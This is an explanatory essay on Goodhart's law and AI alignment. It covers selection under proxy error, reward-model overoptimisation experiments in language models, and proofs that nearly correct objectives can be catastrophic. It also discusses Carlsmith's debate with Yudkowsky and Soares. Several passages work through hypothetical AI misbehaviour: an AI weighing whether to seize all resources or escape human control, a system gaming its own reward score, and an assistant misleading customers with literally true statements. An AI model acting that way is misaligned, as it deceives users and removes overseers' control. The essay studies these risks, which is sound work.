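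A falling correlation among the selected options doesn't show that selection is doing harm, because their average true value can still be rising. In the example above, the correlation between score and true value is 0.9 over all options, 0.54 among the top 1% by score, and 0.36 among the top millionth, but the average true value rises from 2.4 in the top 1% to about 4.5 in the top millionth. The correlation falls because selection leaves a narrow range of scores, so differences in Z explain more of the remaining variation.

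El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this correlation goes to zero very slowly when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the normal case "benign". They show that the true value rises without limit even when the error depends on the goal, as long as the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error.

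### When the error has a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns are a standard example. Heavy-tailed errors can undo the benefit of selection even when the proxy and the true value are almost perfectly correlated.

Suppose true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy scores 999 options in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining option has a flaw that adds at least one point to its score, and the chance that the flaw adds more than *x* points is 1/x³. Flaws are equally common among good and bad options. The correlation between score and true value is then 0.9985. The table shows the effect of keeping only the options above a given score.

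| Minimum score | Bits of selection | Average true value of the options kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 29.9 | 0.03 |

As the minimum score rises, the options kept are mostly good at first. At a minimum of 4, nearly half of them are flawed, and at 5 about 97% are. Above 5, a higher score reflects little except a larger error, so the average true value of the options kept falls back to that of an option picked at random.

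*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that error and true value are independent, that the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above), and that the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter. Under these conditions, the expected true value returns to its average over all options as the minimum score rises, so selection achieves nothing. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic, though it is a disaster only if the average option is disastrous.

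They also prove a contrasting result for errors whose tails fall off fast enough. If true value is independent of such an error and has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the minimum score rises.

If the error is independent of true value, whether the case is mild or severe depends on how quickly large errors become rare. To score 100, an average option needs an error of 100, while an option with a true value of 3 needs an error of 97. Under the 1/x³ rule, the smaller error is only about 10% more likely, so a score of 100 is only weak evidence that an option is the better one. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller error would be about 10¹²⁸ times as likely.

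Exponential errors are the boundary case, because each extra point of error reduces the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this case with a goal that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Raising the required score at first raises the expected goal, but then has no further effect. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, higher scores among the top options are associated with lower true value.

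They find the strong form when the goal is again between 0 and 1 but the error follows a power law, like the 1/x³ rule. From this case they derive a rough limit on safe selection: the smallest fraction of options to keep is √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. For a correlation of 0.9, this minimum is 48%, or about one bit of selection. For 0.99, it is 14%, or 2.8 bits. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

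These limits depend heavily on how the goal's values are distributed. When both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, extreme scores mostly come from excellent options, so the proxy tracks the goal almost perfectly among the highest scorers. Even when the error had the heavier tail, harm began only at around 22 bits of selection in one example. The correlation between proxy and goal is therefore not enough to determine how much selection will cause harm.

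### When the error depends on true value

A light-tailed error guarantees the mild case only if the error is independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is normally distributed and the proxy has no error for options more than one standard deviation from average. For all other options, the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, so the proxy is unbiased at every true value.

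An option with no error needs a true value of 10 to score 10, which is extraordinarily rare. An ordinary option can score 10 with an error of about 9, or 4.5 of the error's standard deviations. Nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to ordinary options. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value should approach one, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the options at the top of the ordinary range need the smallest errors. With either limit, more selection can't produce an excellent option.

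The result can be worse if large errors tend to occur for bad options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal can't fall below zero and a heavy-tailed error is usually larger when the goal is small. A very high score is then a sign of a bad option, and selection pushes the goal toward its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal has no minimum, its expected value can fall without limit, even when the error has the same average and variance for every value of the goal. These constructions prove that a small average error is compatible with extreme harm, but they don't establish how often real objectives have such errors.

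El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommendation system that adjusts its next suggestion to the user's feedback. What users like depends partly on a fixed taste and partly on what the system has already shown them. The measure used to choose among versions of the system represented the fixed taste correctly but underestimated the effect of past content.

In a simulation, the researchers drew 100,000 versions at random. The goal and the measure had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the goal scored about 56,500 on it, while the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, less than 2% as much. A single wrong assumption about users was enough to cause this gap. The researchers describe the simulation as very simple and don't treat it as compelling evidence about real systems.

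### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking its goal once people or machines optimise it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four forms in 2018. The regressional form follows from any imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The tallest recruits will be good at basketball on average, but their skill will be less exceptional than their height.

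In the extremal form, selection leads to cases where the proxy and the goal are related differently than in ordinary cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model, a network that scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may learn that length is good in general. Suppose the training answers had at most 500 words and readers lose patience after 600. Picking the best of four ordinary answers does no harm, but a search through millions may find a 5,000-word answer that scores very high and is useless.

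The regressional form is easier to correct. *Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayes' rule, which combines the score with knowledge of how large errors usually are. In the normal example, this means multiplying each score by 0.9 to predict the true value. In the heavy-tailed example, someone who knew how common the flaws were could calculate that a score near 3 predicts a higher true value than a score of 10. The training data give no basis for correcting the scores of the long answers, because no answer in the data had 5,000 words.

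But regressional Goodhart isn't always mild. The heavy-tailed example is regressional, because the proxy is the true value plus an independent error at every score, yet strong selection destroys the whole benefit. Regressional Goodhart is mild when the distribution is normal or when the errors can't exceed a small limit.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also summarises the other two forms. In the causal form, proxy and goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, as when a coach puts players in thicker shoes to make them taller. In the adversarial form, somebody games the chosen proxy.

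### Overoptimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how true value changes as language models optimise a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human with a reward model with six billion parameters and treated its scores, which they call gold scores, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels.

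They then optimised the smaller models' scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores train the language model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the model's answers before and after. For best-of-*n*, it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. Picking the best of 2²⁰ answers gives 12.9 nats, or 18.6 bits. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement R in gold score followed these formulas:

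- Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model: α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation undoes it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-*n* would peak at *d* = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats (9 bits), with an improvement of 1.25. At four times that divergence, the improvement would be gone, and beyond that the answers would be worse than the original model's.

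Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for *n* up to about 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

The decline in gold scores rules out the mild case, in which true value is normally distributed and the error is independent and either normally distributed or small. Gao and colleagues show that in this case the gold score must keep rising with the proxy score. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers become less and less like those the reward model learned from.

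They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. A model can change its answers in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without selecting for anything. Bits of KL divergence are therefore only a rough measure of bits of selection for best-of-*n*, and an unreliable one for reinforcement learning.

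The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy-tailed errors could explain such results. They examined how two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored random strings of tokens, and how the larger model scored text written by a language model. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, although one test of the larger model on random strings was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed, but don't prove it.

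The best string found in a search for unusually high scores was so improbable that a language model producing it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, or about 19 bits, and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward on average. Best-of-*n* sampling would gain far more reward at the same divergence.

Optimisation should keep helping if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, but Gao and colleagues found that it did harm. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value, so that whatever makes an answer's score misleadingly high may also make the answer bad. They add that a better search might still find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

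### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect overoptimisation to the amount of information people supply. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Designers collect M comparisons, and the trained system may move at most K nats from the original one. The average improvement can't exceed

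σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

The two terms in the minimum are separate limits. The first comes from the budget, since K nats allow roughly as much selection as picking the best of eᴷ answers. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the designers know nothing about any others, so they can't do better than pick the best of those 2M. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the bound, even when the people comparing answers make random errors.

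With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 1, the second limit is about 19 bits of useful selection, even though the comparisons could carry up to 300,000 bits of information about preferences. Each further bit of selection requires about twice as many comparisons. But in this model, judging one answer reveals nothing about any other, whereas a real reward model can learn from one polite answer to recognise another.

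Aouad and colleagues tested how the improvement depends on M. They took the true scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they tried best-of-*n* sampling with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average true score.

For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The improvement therefore grows very slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The results were similar when random errors reversed about a third of the labels.

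The test doesn't establish the exact formula, because a curve based on ln M without the square root did almost as well for the smallest model, at 99.0%. The researchers also found each peak by looking at the true scores. A developer who has only the proxy sees its score keep rising after the peak and needs other evidence to know when to stop.

All these experiments treated another model's score as the truth, so they don't measure errors in the human judgements themselves. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which a system deliberately manipulates its own score. They warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that are capable of it.

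## Whether a nearly correct objective can still lead to disaster

A nearly correct objective might be slightly wrong about every outcome, badly wrong about a few, or right about everything except one thing it leaves out. It might also include everything people value but give some of it the wrong weight. The harm a powerful optimiser can do depends on which of these errors its objective contains.

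### A small error everywhere

Let U(x) be the true utility of an outcome *x*, and P(x) the score that a proxy gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let *a* be the outcome with the highest true utility and *b* the outcome with the highest proxy score. Then:

- U(b) ≥ P(b) − ε, because the proxy overrates *b* by at most ε.
- P(b) ≥ P(a), because *b* has the highest proxy score.
- P(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the proxy underrates *a* by at most ε.

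If a proxy is within ε of the true utility U for every outcome, then U(b) ≥ U(a) − 2ε, where a is the best outcome and b is the one with the highest proxy score. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true utility. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.05, the loss can't exceed 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if the proxy score is 0.05 too low for an outcome worth 0.60 and 0.05 too high for one worth 0.50. Both then score 0.55, and the system may pick the worse one.

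This bound is the same for ten options as for ten billion. It doesn't apply to the heavy-tailed errors that made strong selection fail in the previous section, because those errors had no upper limit. Where the bound does apply, a large loss requires a large error in the proxy's score for either the best outcome or the chosen one. For a loss of 0.9 on the same scale, at least one of those errors must be 0.45 or more.

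Developers can't check every outcome, so they test a sample. Suppose a proxy scores 999,999 of a million plans exactly right but gives the top score to the worst plan. A test of 10,000 random plans has only a 1% chance of including that plan. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random plans will pick it about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that searches all million will pick it every time. Accuracy on a sample is therefore good evidence that a weak optimiser will avoid the worst plan, but poor evidence that a strong one will.

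### Leaving out something people value

An objective that omits something people value may work well as long as the omitted thing stays roughly constant. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine optimises such an objective without limit.

In one model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Increasing any attribute always uses up some of a limited supply of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the machine a proxy objective that counts only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as resources allow.

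If the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, so the world would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity, and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with the values in the first row of this table.

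| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while true utility first rises to 20, its maximum, and then falls below its starting point. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility also eventually fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

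They also prove that the harm has no limit when two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every number *u*, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least *u* form a compact set.) This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the one before. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then, for any given level of utility, the machine eventually brings true utility down to that level or below, whatever optimisation method it uses.

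### When the omission makes things worse

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition doesn't identify the harmful cases. Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is x + y, the resource constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

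Optimizing the proxy reduces true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. In the second case, the lower bound on beauty prevents the machine from doing any damage.

The condition also excludes too much, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 but ranks the states in the same order. The condition no longer holds, but the proxy still leads to a world without beauty.

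He proposes two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every state with the highest possible true utility has more than the minimum of at least one omitted attribute. Optimising the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their minimum, so it can't reach any of these states. Under Actual Balance, the present world has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, and every possible state with the minimum of that attribute is worse than the present. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes the world worse than it is now.

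Neth's example of Actual Balance is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers. But if its current papers have some significance, and no number of worthless papers would make up for losing it, maximising the count will eventually leave the department worse off than it began.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it states that the world would be worse with some omitted attribute at its minimum. The claim that the machine will push the attribute that low depends on assuming that all attributes compete for the same resources. A machine that maximises wheat has a reason to plough up parks, but it gains nothing by making songs worse unless songs use something that wheat needs.

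Neither condition implies that the harm is large. On Neth's bounded scale, a starting state with 3 of each attribute is worth 0.998, and the end state is worth 0.986. He suggests measuring the loss separately, as the difference in true utility between the proxy's end state and either the best possible state or the present one. He also stresses that the results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins.

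### How few errors are enough

An objective can also include everything people value and still misjudge a few outcomes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) at the alignment group Dovetail Research ask how strict a test of an objective would have to be to rule out disaster. They imagine developers who train an agent, confirm that its objective is close to human values in some specified way, and then let it optimise the world.

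Under one definition, an objective is catastrophic if optimising it without limit reduces expected human value to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation. This definition is demanding because it excludes objectives that lead to disaster under some methods but not others.

The simplest model has a finite number of outcomes, N, and humans rate each between 0 and 1. The test guarantees that the agent disagrees with humans on at most a fraction β of the outcomes. Suppose humans don't rate all outcomes the same and rate none of them 1. Then a catastrophic objective can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/N. One error is enough because the agent can rate the worst outcome 1 and agree with humans on all the others.

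Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. Two trains are approaching, and they crash if both turn.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One of the paper's formulas shows the effect of increasing the agent's optimising power, *k*. Each setting's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(kg), where *g* is the agent's score for that setting. The next table applies the formula to the junction, with all four settings equally likely at the start.

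| Power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if the agent's scores were all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

To rule out any error with two switches, a test has to guarantee that the agent is wrong about fewer than one in four settings. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so 20 switches have about a million. Even a guarantee of 99.9999% agreement would allow one error.

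The requirement is looser if humans consider some outcomes perfect. If M outcomes have a human value of exactly 1 and humans use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic objective needs at least M + 1 errors. It has to score every perfect outcome below 1, since otherwise some method of optimisation might settle on one, and it has to score the worst outcome higher than humans do. With 1,000 outcomes, 200 of them perfect, the agent would have to be wrong about 201, or 20.1%. A single error could still do harm, because if the agent gives the worst outcome a score of 1, it ties with the 200 perfect ones and the agent might pick it.

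This protection disappears if humans rate the 200 good outcomes 0.999 instead of 1, because an unlimited optimiser always selects the bad outcome, which still scores 1. A limited optimiser is less sensitive to such a small difference. If all outcomes are equally likely at the start, the formula above makes the bad outcome as likely as the 200 good ones together only when *k* reaches about 5,300. At the railway junction, a *k* of 10 was enough to make a crash the most likely result. The amount of optimisation needed to turn one error into a disaster therefore depends on how many good alternatives there are and how far the error raises the bad outcome's score above theirs.

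### A spike that tests miss

Real outcomes vary continuously, so the researchers' second model describes each outcome with *n* numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. The test guarantees that the probability is less than β that the agent's value for a randomly drawn outcome differs from the human value by more than a tolerance α.

Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic objective passes any such test, however small α and β are and whatever the human values. To build one, they start with the human values, find the worst outcome, and raise the agent's score there to 1 in a thin spike. A few adjustments elsewhere make this the only outcome the agent scores highest. In one dimension, with uniform draws and β = 0.001, the spike has to be narrower than about a thousandth of the range.

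When the world has many dimensions, a region of error can be wide in every one of them and still fill little of the total volume. A box half as wide as the world in each of ten dimensions fills only 1/1,024 of the world's volume. With 100 dimensions, it fills less than one part in 10³⁰. Random tests could therefore miss a broad region in which the agent's values differ smoothly but completely from human ones.

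A guarantee that the error is small everywhere would exclude the spike, by the 2ε bound. But Cross and colleagues doubt that any feasible training could provide this guarantee, because a change in a tiny region can greatly alter the largest error. Testing only the worst outcome also helps little. If there is a single worst outcome, the test rules out complete catastrophe, but some objectives that pass can still bring human value arbitrarily close to its minimum.

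### Everything counted, at the wrong rates

In their third model, the agent values every attribute that humans value, but it may trade them off at different rates. The resulting loss depends on which combinations are possible. Suppose people value 2*a* + *b* and the agent values *a* + 2*b*. If *a* and *b* can add up to at most 10, people would choose all *a*, worth 20 to them, while the agent would choose all *b*, worth 10 to them, which loses half the value. If the limit is instead *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100, the agent's choice is worth 17.9 to people, about a fifth less than the best possible value of 22.4.

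An agent that wants more of every attribute always moves toward an efficient outcome, where more of one attribute would mean less of another. If the attributes are bounded, the worst outcome such an agent can bring about is therefore the efficient outcome that people like least. Cross and colleagues prove that every efficient outcome is the one some such agent likes best.

One example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals, but customers like them less. At one extreme of the efficient trade-offs between the two, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. An objective can value both meals and satisfaction and still rank this outcome highest, although the owners hoped for a compromise.

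The owners still get a great many meals. An agent of this type can reach the worst possible outcome only if some outcome can't be compared with any other, meaning that no alternative has at least as much of everything and none has at most as much of everything. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but unnatural. Counting everything people value therefore usually rules out the very worst results, but leaving out an attribute does not.

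### Whether training would find such objectives

These theorems prove that catastrophic objectives exist and can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues point this out. They call the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural objectives to pass a strict test would be well aligned with human values. Calculating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior over objectives, and a simplicity prior can give almost any answer, depending on the reference machine.

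The experimental evidence is mixed. Goldstein and colleagues built their bad image classifiers on purpose, and ordinary training did not produce them. However, the reward models that Gao and colleagues overoptimised did come from ordinary training. Overoptimising them caused a real loss, but it was far from the worst possible, so the existence proofs probably overstate how bad a typical trained proxy is.

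### From proofs to value fragility

Value fragility is the broader claim that strongly optimising slightly wrong values leaves little that is good by the right values. Carlsmith traces the reasoning behind it to extremal Goodhart, where the slightly wrong objective and the right one mostly agree among familiar options, but not in the much larger space that extreme optimisation searches. On this reasoning, the option that scores highest on the wrong objective is no better by the right values than a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless to us. Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, because it doesn't explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

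He also cites Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific differences. The examples remove boredom, contact with reality or consciousness. Some different values are also compatible even under extreme optimisation. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied by a world that another agent has filled with them. Someone who only wants to prevent suffering might accept a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, because none of them can suffer.

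Whether disaster requires extreme optimisation depends on how much the AI's values differ from human values. Even a mild effort to make paperclips creates almost nothing that people value, but an AI that wants paperclips has values that are more than slightly wrong. Carlsmith thinks a more realistic case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean.

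Suppose an assistant counts any literally true statement as honest, even if it misleads. In most conversations, it will give the same answers as an honest assistant. The two will differ much more if the first searches through millions of literally true statements for the one most likely to make a customer buy something. Similar values seem to lead to very different results only when the search is extreme, but nobody knows how much search it takes for a given difference in values.

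A powerful AI might not optimise as hard as the paperclip example suggests. That example assumes an agent that wants only one thing, values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, and cares about the whole future. An agent could be very capable without having these traits.

Suppose an AI can either keep 1% of all resources peacefully or try to seize everything, with a 95% chance of success, and end up with nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to its resources, peace is worth 0.01 and the attempt is worth 0.95. But if its values are satiable, so that the first 1% of resources provides 99% of its maximum utility, peace is worth 0.99 and the attempt is worth 0.95, so it would do better to keep the peace.

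An AI with satiable values can still have bad goals, and it would seize everything for the last 1% of value if it could do so without risking or losing anything. A small concern for what humans want could then be enough to stop it, because it could leave people nearly all the resources and give up very little by its own standards.

### Several agents and the problem with humans

Carlsmith doubts that competition between several AIs would be enough to prevent a disaster if none of them had the right values. A world in which staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers fight and trade may be better than a world with only one of them, but perhaps not by much. If they divide the universe and each optimises its share to the limit, people may find every share worthless. The AIs could also agree to pursue one combined objective, which would leave humans facing a single wrong objective again.

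A commenter on his essay gives a reason for more optimism. If adding powerful agents with different values always made the world worse for us, ordinary population growth would too, since every additional person has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. But the commenter doubts that people would be better off with 800 million people on the planet than with eight billion. The commenter grants that AIs might be different if they were warlike or united against humans. Yudkowsky expects AIs to differ in another way, by being so much stronger than humans that people would have nothing to offer them in trade and no way to defend themselves.

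The argument for value fragility also applies to differences between humans, because it sets no minimum on how much two objectives must differ before disaster follows. Carlsmith has friends who would welcome a future without boredom or without contact with reality, two losses that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. If they would still welcome such a future after careful reflection, the argument implies that giving them unlimited power would be about as bad by Yudkowsky's standards as giving it to a paperclip maximiser.

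Similar views can also diverge at the extreme. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want to eliminate suffering, even if nothing is left. Classical utilitarians might also disagree with each other over slightly different definitions of the best pleasure. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that you can trust only yourself, and only as you are now, because your values may change after you read a book or fall in love.

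One can avoid this conclusion by claiming that people's values converge when they reflect long enough. Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. But he thinks many humans with unlimited power would create a far better world than one full of paperclips. If he is right, either human values converge or small differences in values matter less than the argument implies. Evidence that small differences matter less would also be a reason to worry less about small errors in an AI's values.

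The comparison with humans also shows how demanding the standard is, since no society has ever had to find a person whom everyone could trust to arrange the whole universe unchecked. Humans with different values live together partly because laws, institutions and other people limit what each of them can do. The same could be true of AIs, but only if no AI or group of AIs becomes strong enough to ignore those limits.

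### How human-like safe motivations must be

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. They expect these drives to lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. Carlsmith replied to them shortly before he was due to start a job at Anthropic, an AI company.

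He accepts that if an AI has long-term goals that are not exactly right and optimises them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to humans. He also accepts that current methods probably can't give an AI goals that are exactly right. But he thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and never tries to escape human control.

The motivations that matter most here concern actions rather than outcomes, and philosophers call them non-consequentialist. An AI that refuses to lie, for example, rejects any action that involves lying. It doesn't try to minimise the total number of lies, and it won't lie today even to prevent itself from telling five lies tomorrow. Carlsmith argues that such motivations tolerate more error, because they only have to prevent dangerous behaviour in the situations the AI meets.

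He compares such an AI with an image classifier. Classifiers make mistakes that no human would, particularly on images designed to fool them (adversarial examples). Yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in their training data. An AI with strange motivations might likewise be safe enough in practice.

Carlsmith's evidence is that language models learn what people mean by helpfulness and honesty early in training, from human text. Evolution, by contrast, could not make early humans care about genetic fitness as such, since they had no concept of it. Understanding a concept doesn't guarantee being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks it makes that motivation more likely. He adds that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that often carries over to new situations. When he wrote, the misbehaviour he knew of mostly served goals that people could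 recognise, such as completing a task, though he warned that this could change fast.

The two sides also disagree about how easily an AI's drive for power would outweigh its other motives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that among an AI's many drives, at least one will never be satisfied, so more resources will always be useful to it. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI *a* reason to seize power, but that this reason is decisive only if seizing power has almost no downside for the AI. Otherwise, the AI may be content enough without it, unwilling to take the necessary steps, or deterred by the risk of failure. He also points out that even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would have a reason to take control, because it could then do more good. Correct values alone would therefore not keep an AI under human control.

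Relying on rules about actions has a weakness, because people will still want some AIs to pursue long-term results. Suppose a company tells an AI to make as much money as possible over several years without breaking the law or lying. The AI will look for the most profitable plan that the prohibitions allow. If its idea of lying is slightly wrong, the most profitable plan may deceive people in a way the AI doesn't count as lying. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy.

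The comparison with image classifiers is also limited. A classifier usually receives pictures that people took for other reasons, so its mistakes on adversarial examples rarely matter. An AI that searches for plans generates its own cases, and its search favours those where the prohibition fails, much as an unlimited optimiser finds the spike in Cross and colleagues' model. The amount of error a prohibition can tolerate therefore depends on how hard the AI searches for ways around it and how many harmful ones exist.

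Carlsmith also concedes that strange motivations make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation. He places most of his hope in systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone builds much stronger ones. He thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power over humans, although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

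## A proof that a safe objective needs very many bits

In the models of Cross and colleagues, one wrong score can be enough for disaster, but the models can't be used to calculate how many bits would prevent it. Marklund and colleagues derive a formula for this number in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that optimises a fixed proxy without limit will perform catastrophically on average unless the proxy contains enough information about the true reward. They argue that the amount needed would be prohibitive in practice, but their formula can give anything from a few bits to more data than the whole internet contains, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

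### Designer, agent and environment

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The agent chooses a policy, here a complete plan of action, and the environment turns that policy into an outcome. An outcome can be a very long record of everything the agent will observe. The true reward, r\*, scores each outcome from −1 to 1 by how much the designer wants it. The designer sends the agent information about r\*, which the agent uses to build a proxy reward, r̂. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

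The proxy is fixed before the agent learns about the environment, so the designer has to specify which outcomes are acceptable in every situation, without first seeing which outcomes are possible.

Both rewards depend only on the outcome, which makes them consequentialist. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. But they leave the agent free to use any method that leads to a high score. The model doesn't cover objectives based directly on the agent's actions, such as training it to copy what human experts do.

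### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an agent that knows nothing with one that is highly competent but has an arbitrary goal.

An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay on the floor. It is useless, but not competent enough to do much harm. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected true reward that any uninformed policy can achieve. It is roughly the value of the world before anyone deployed the AI.

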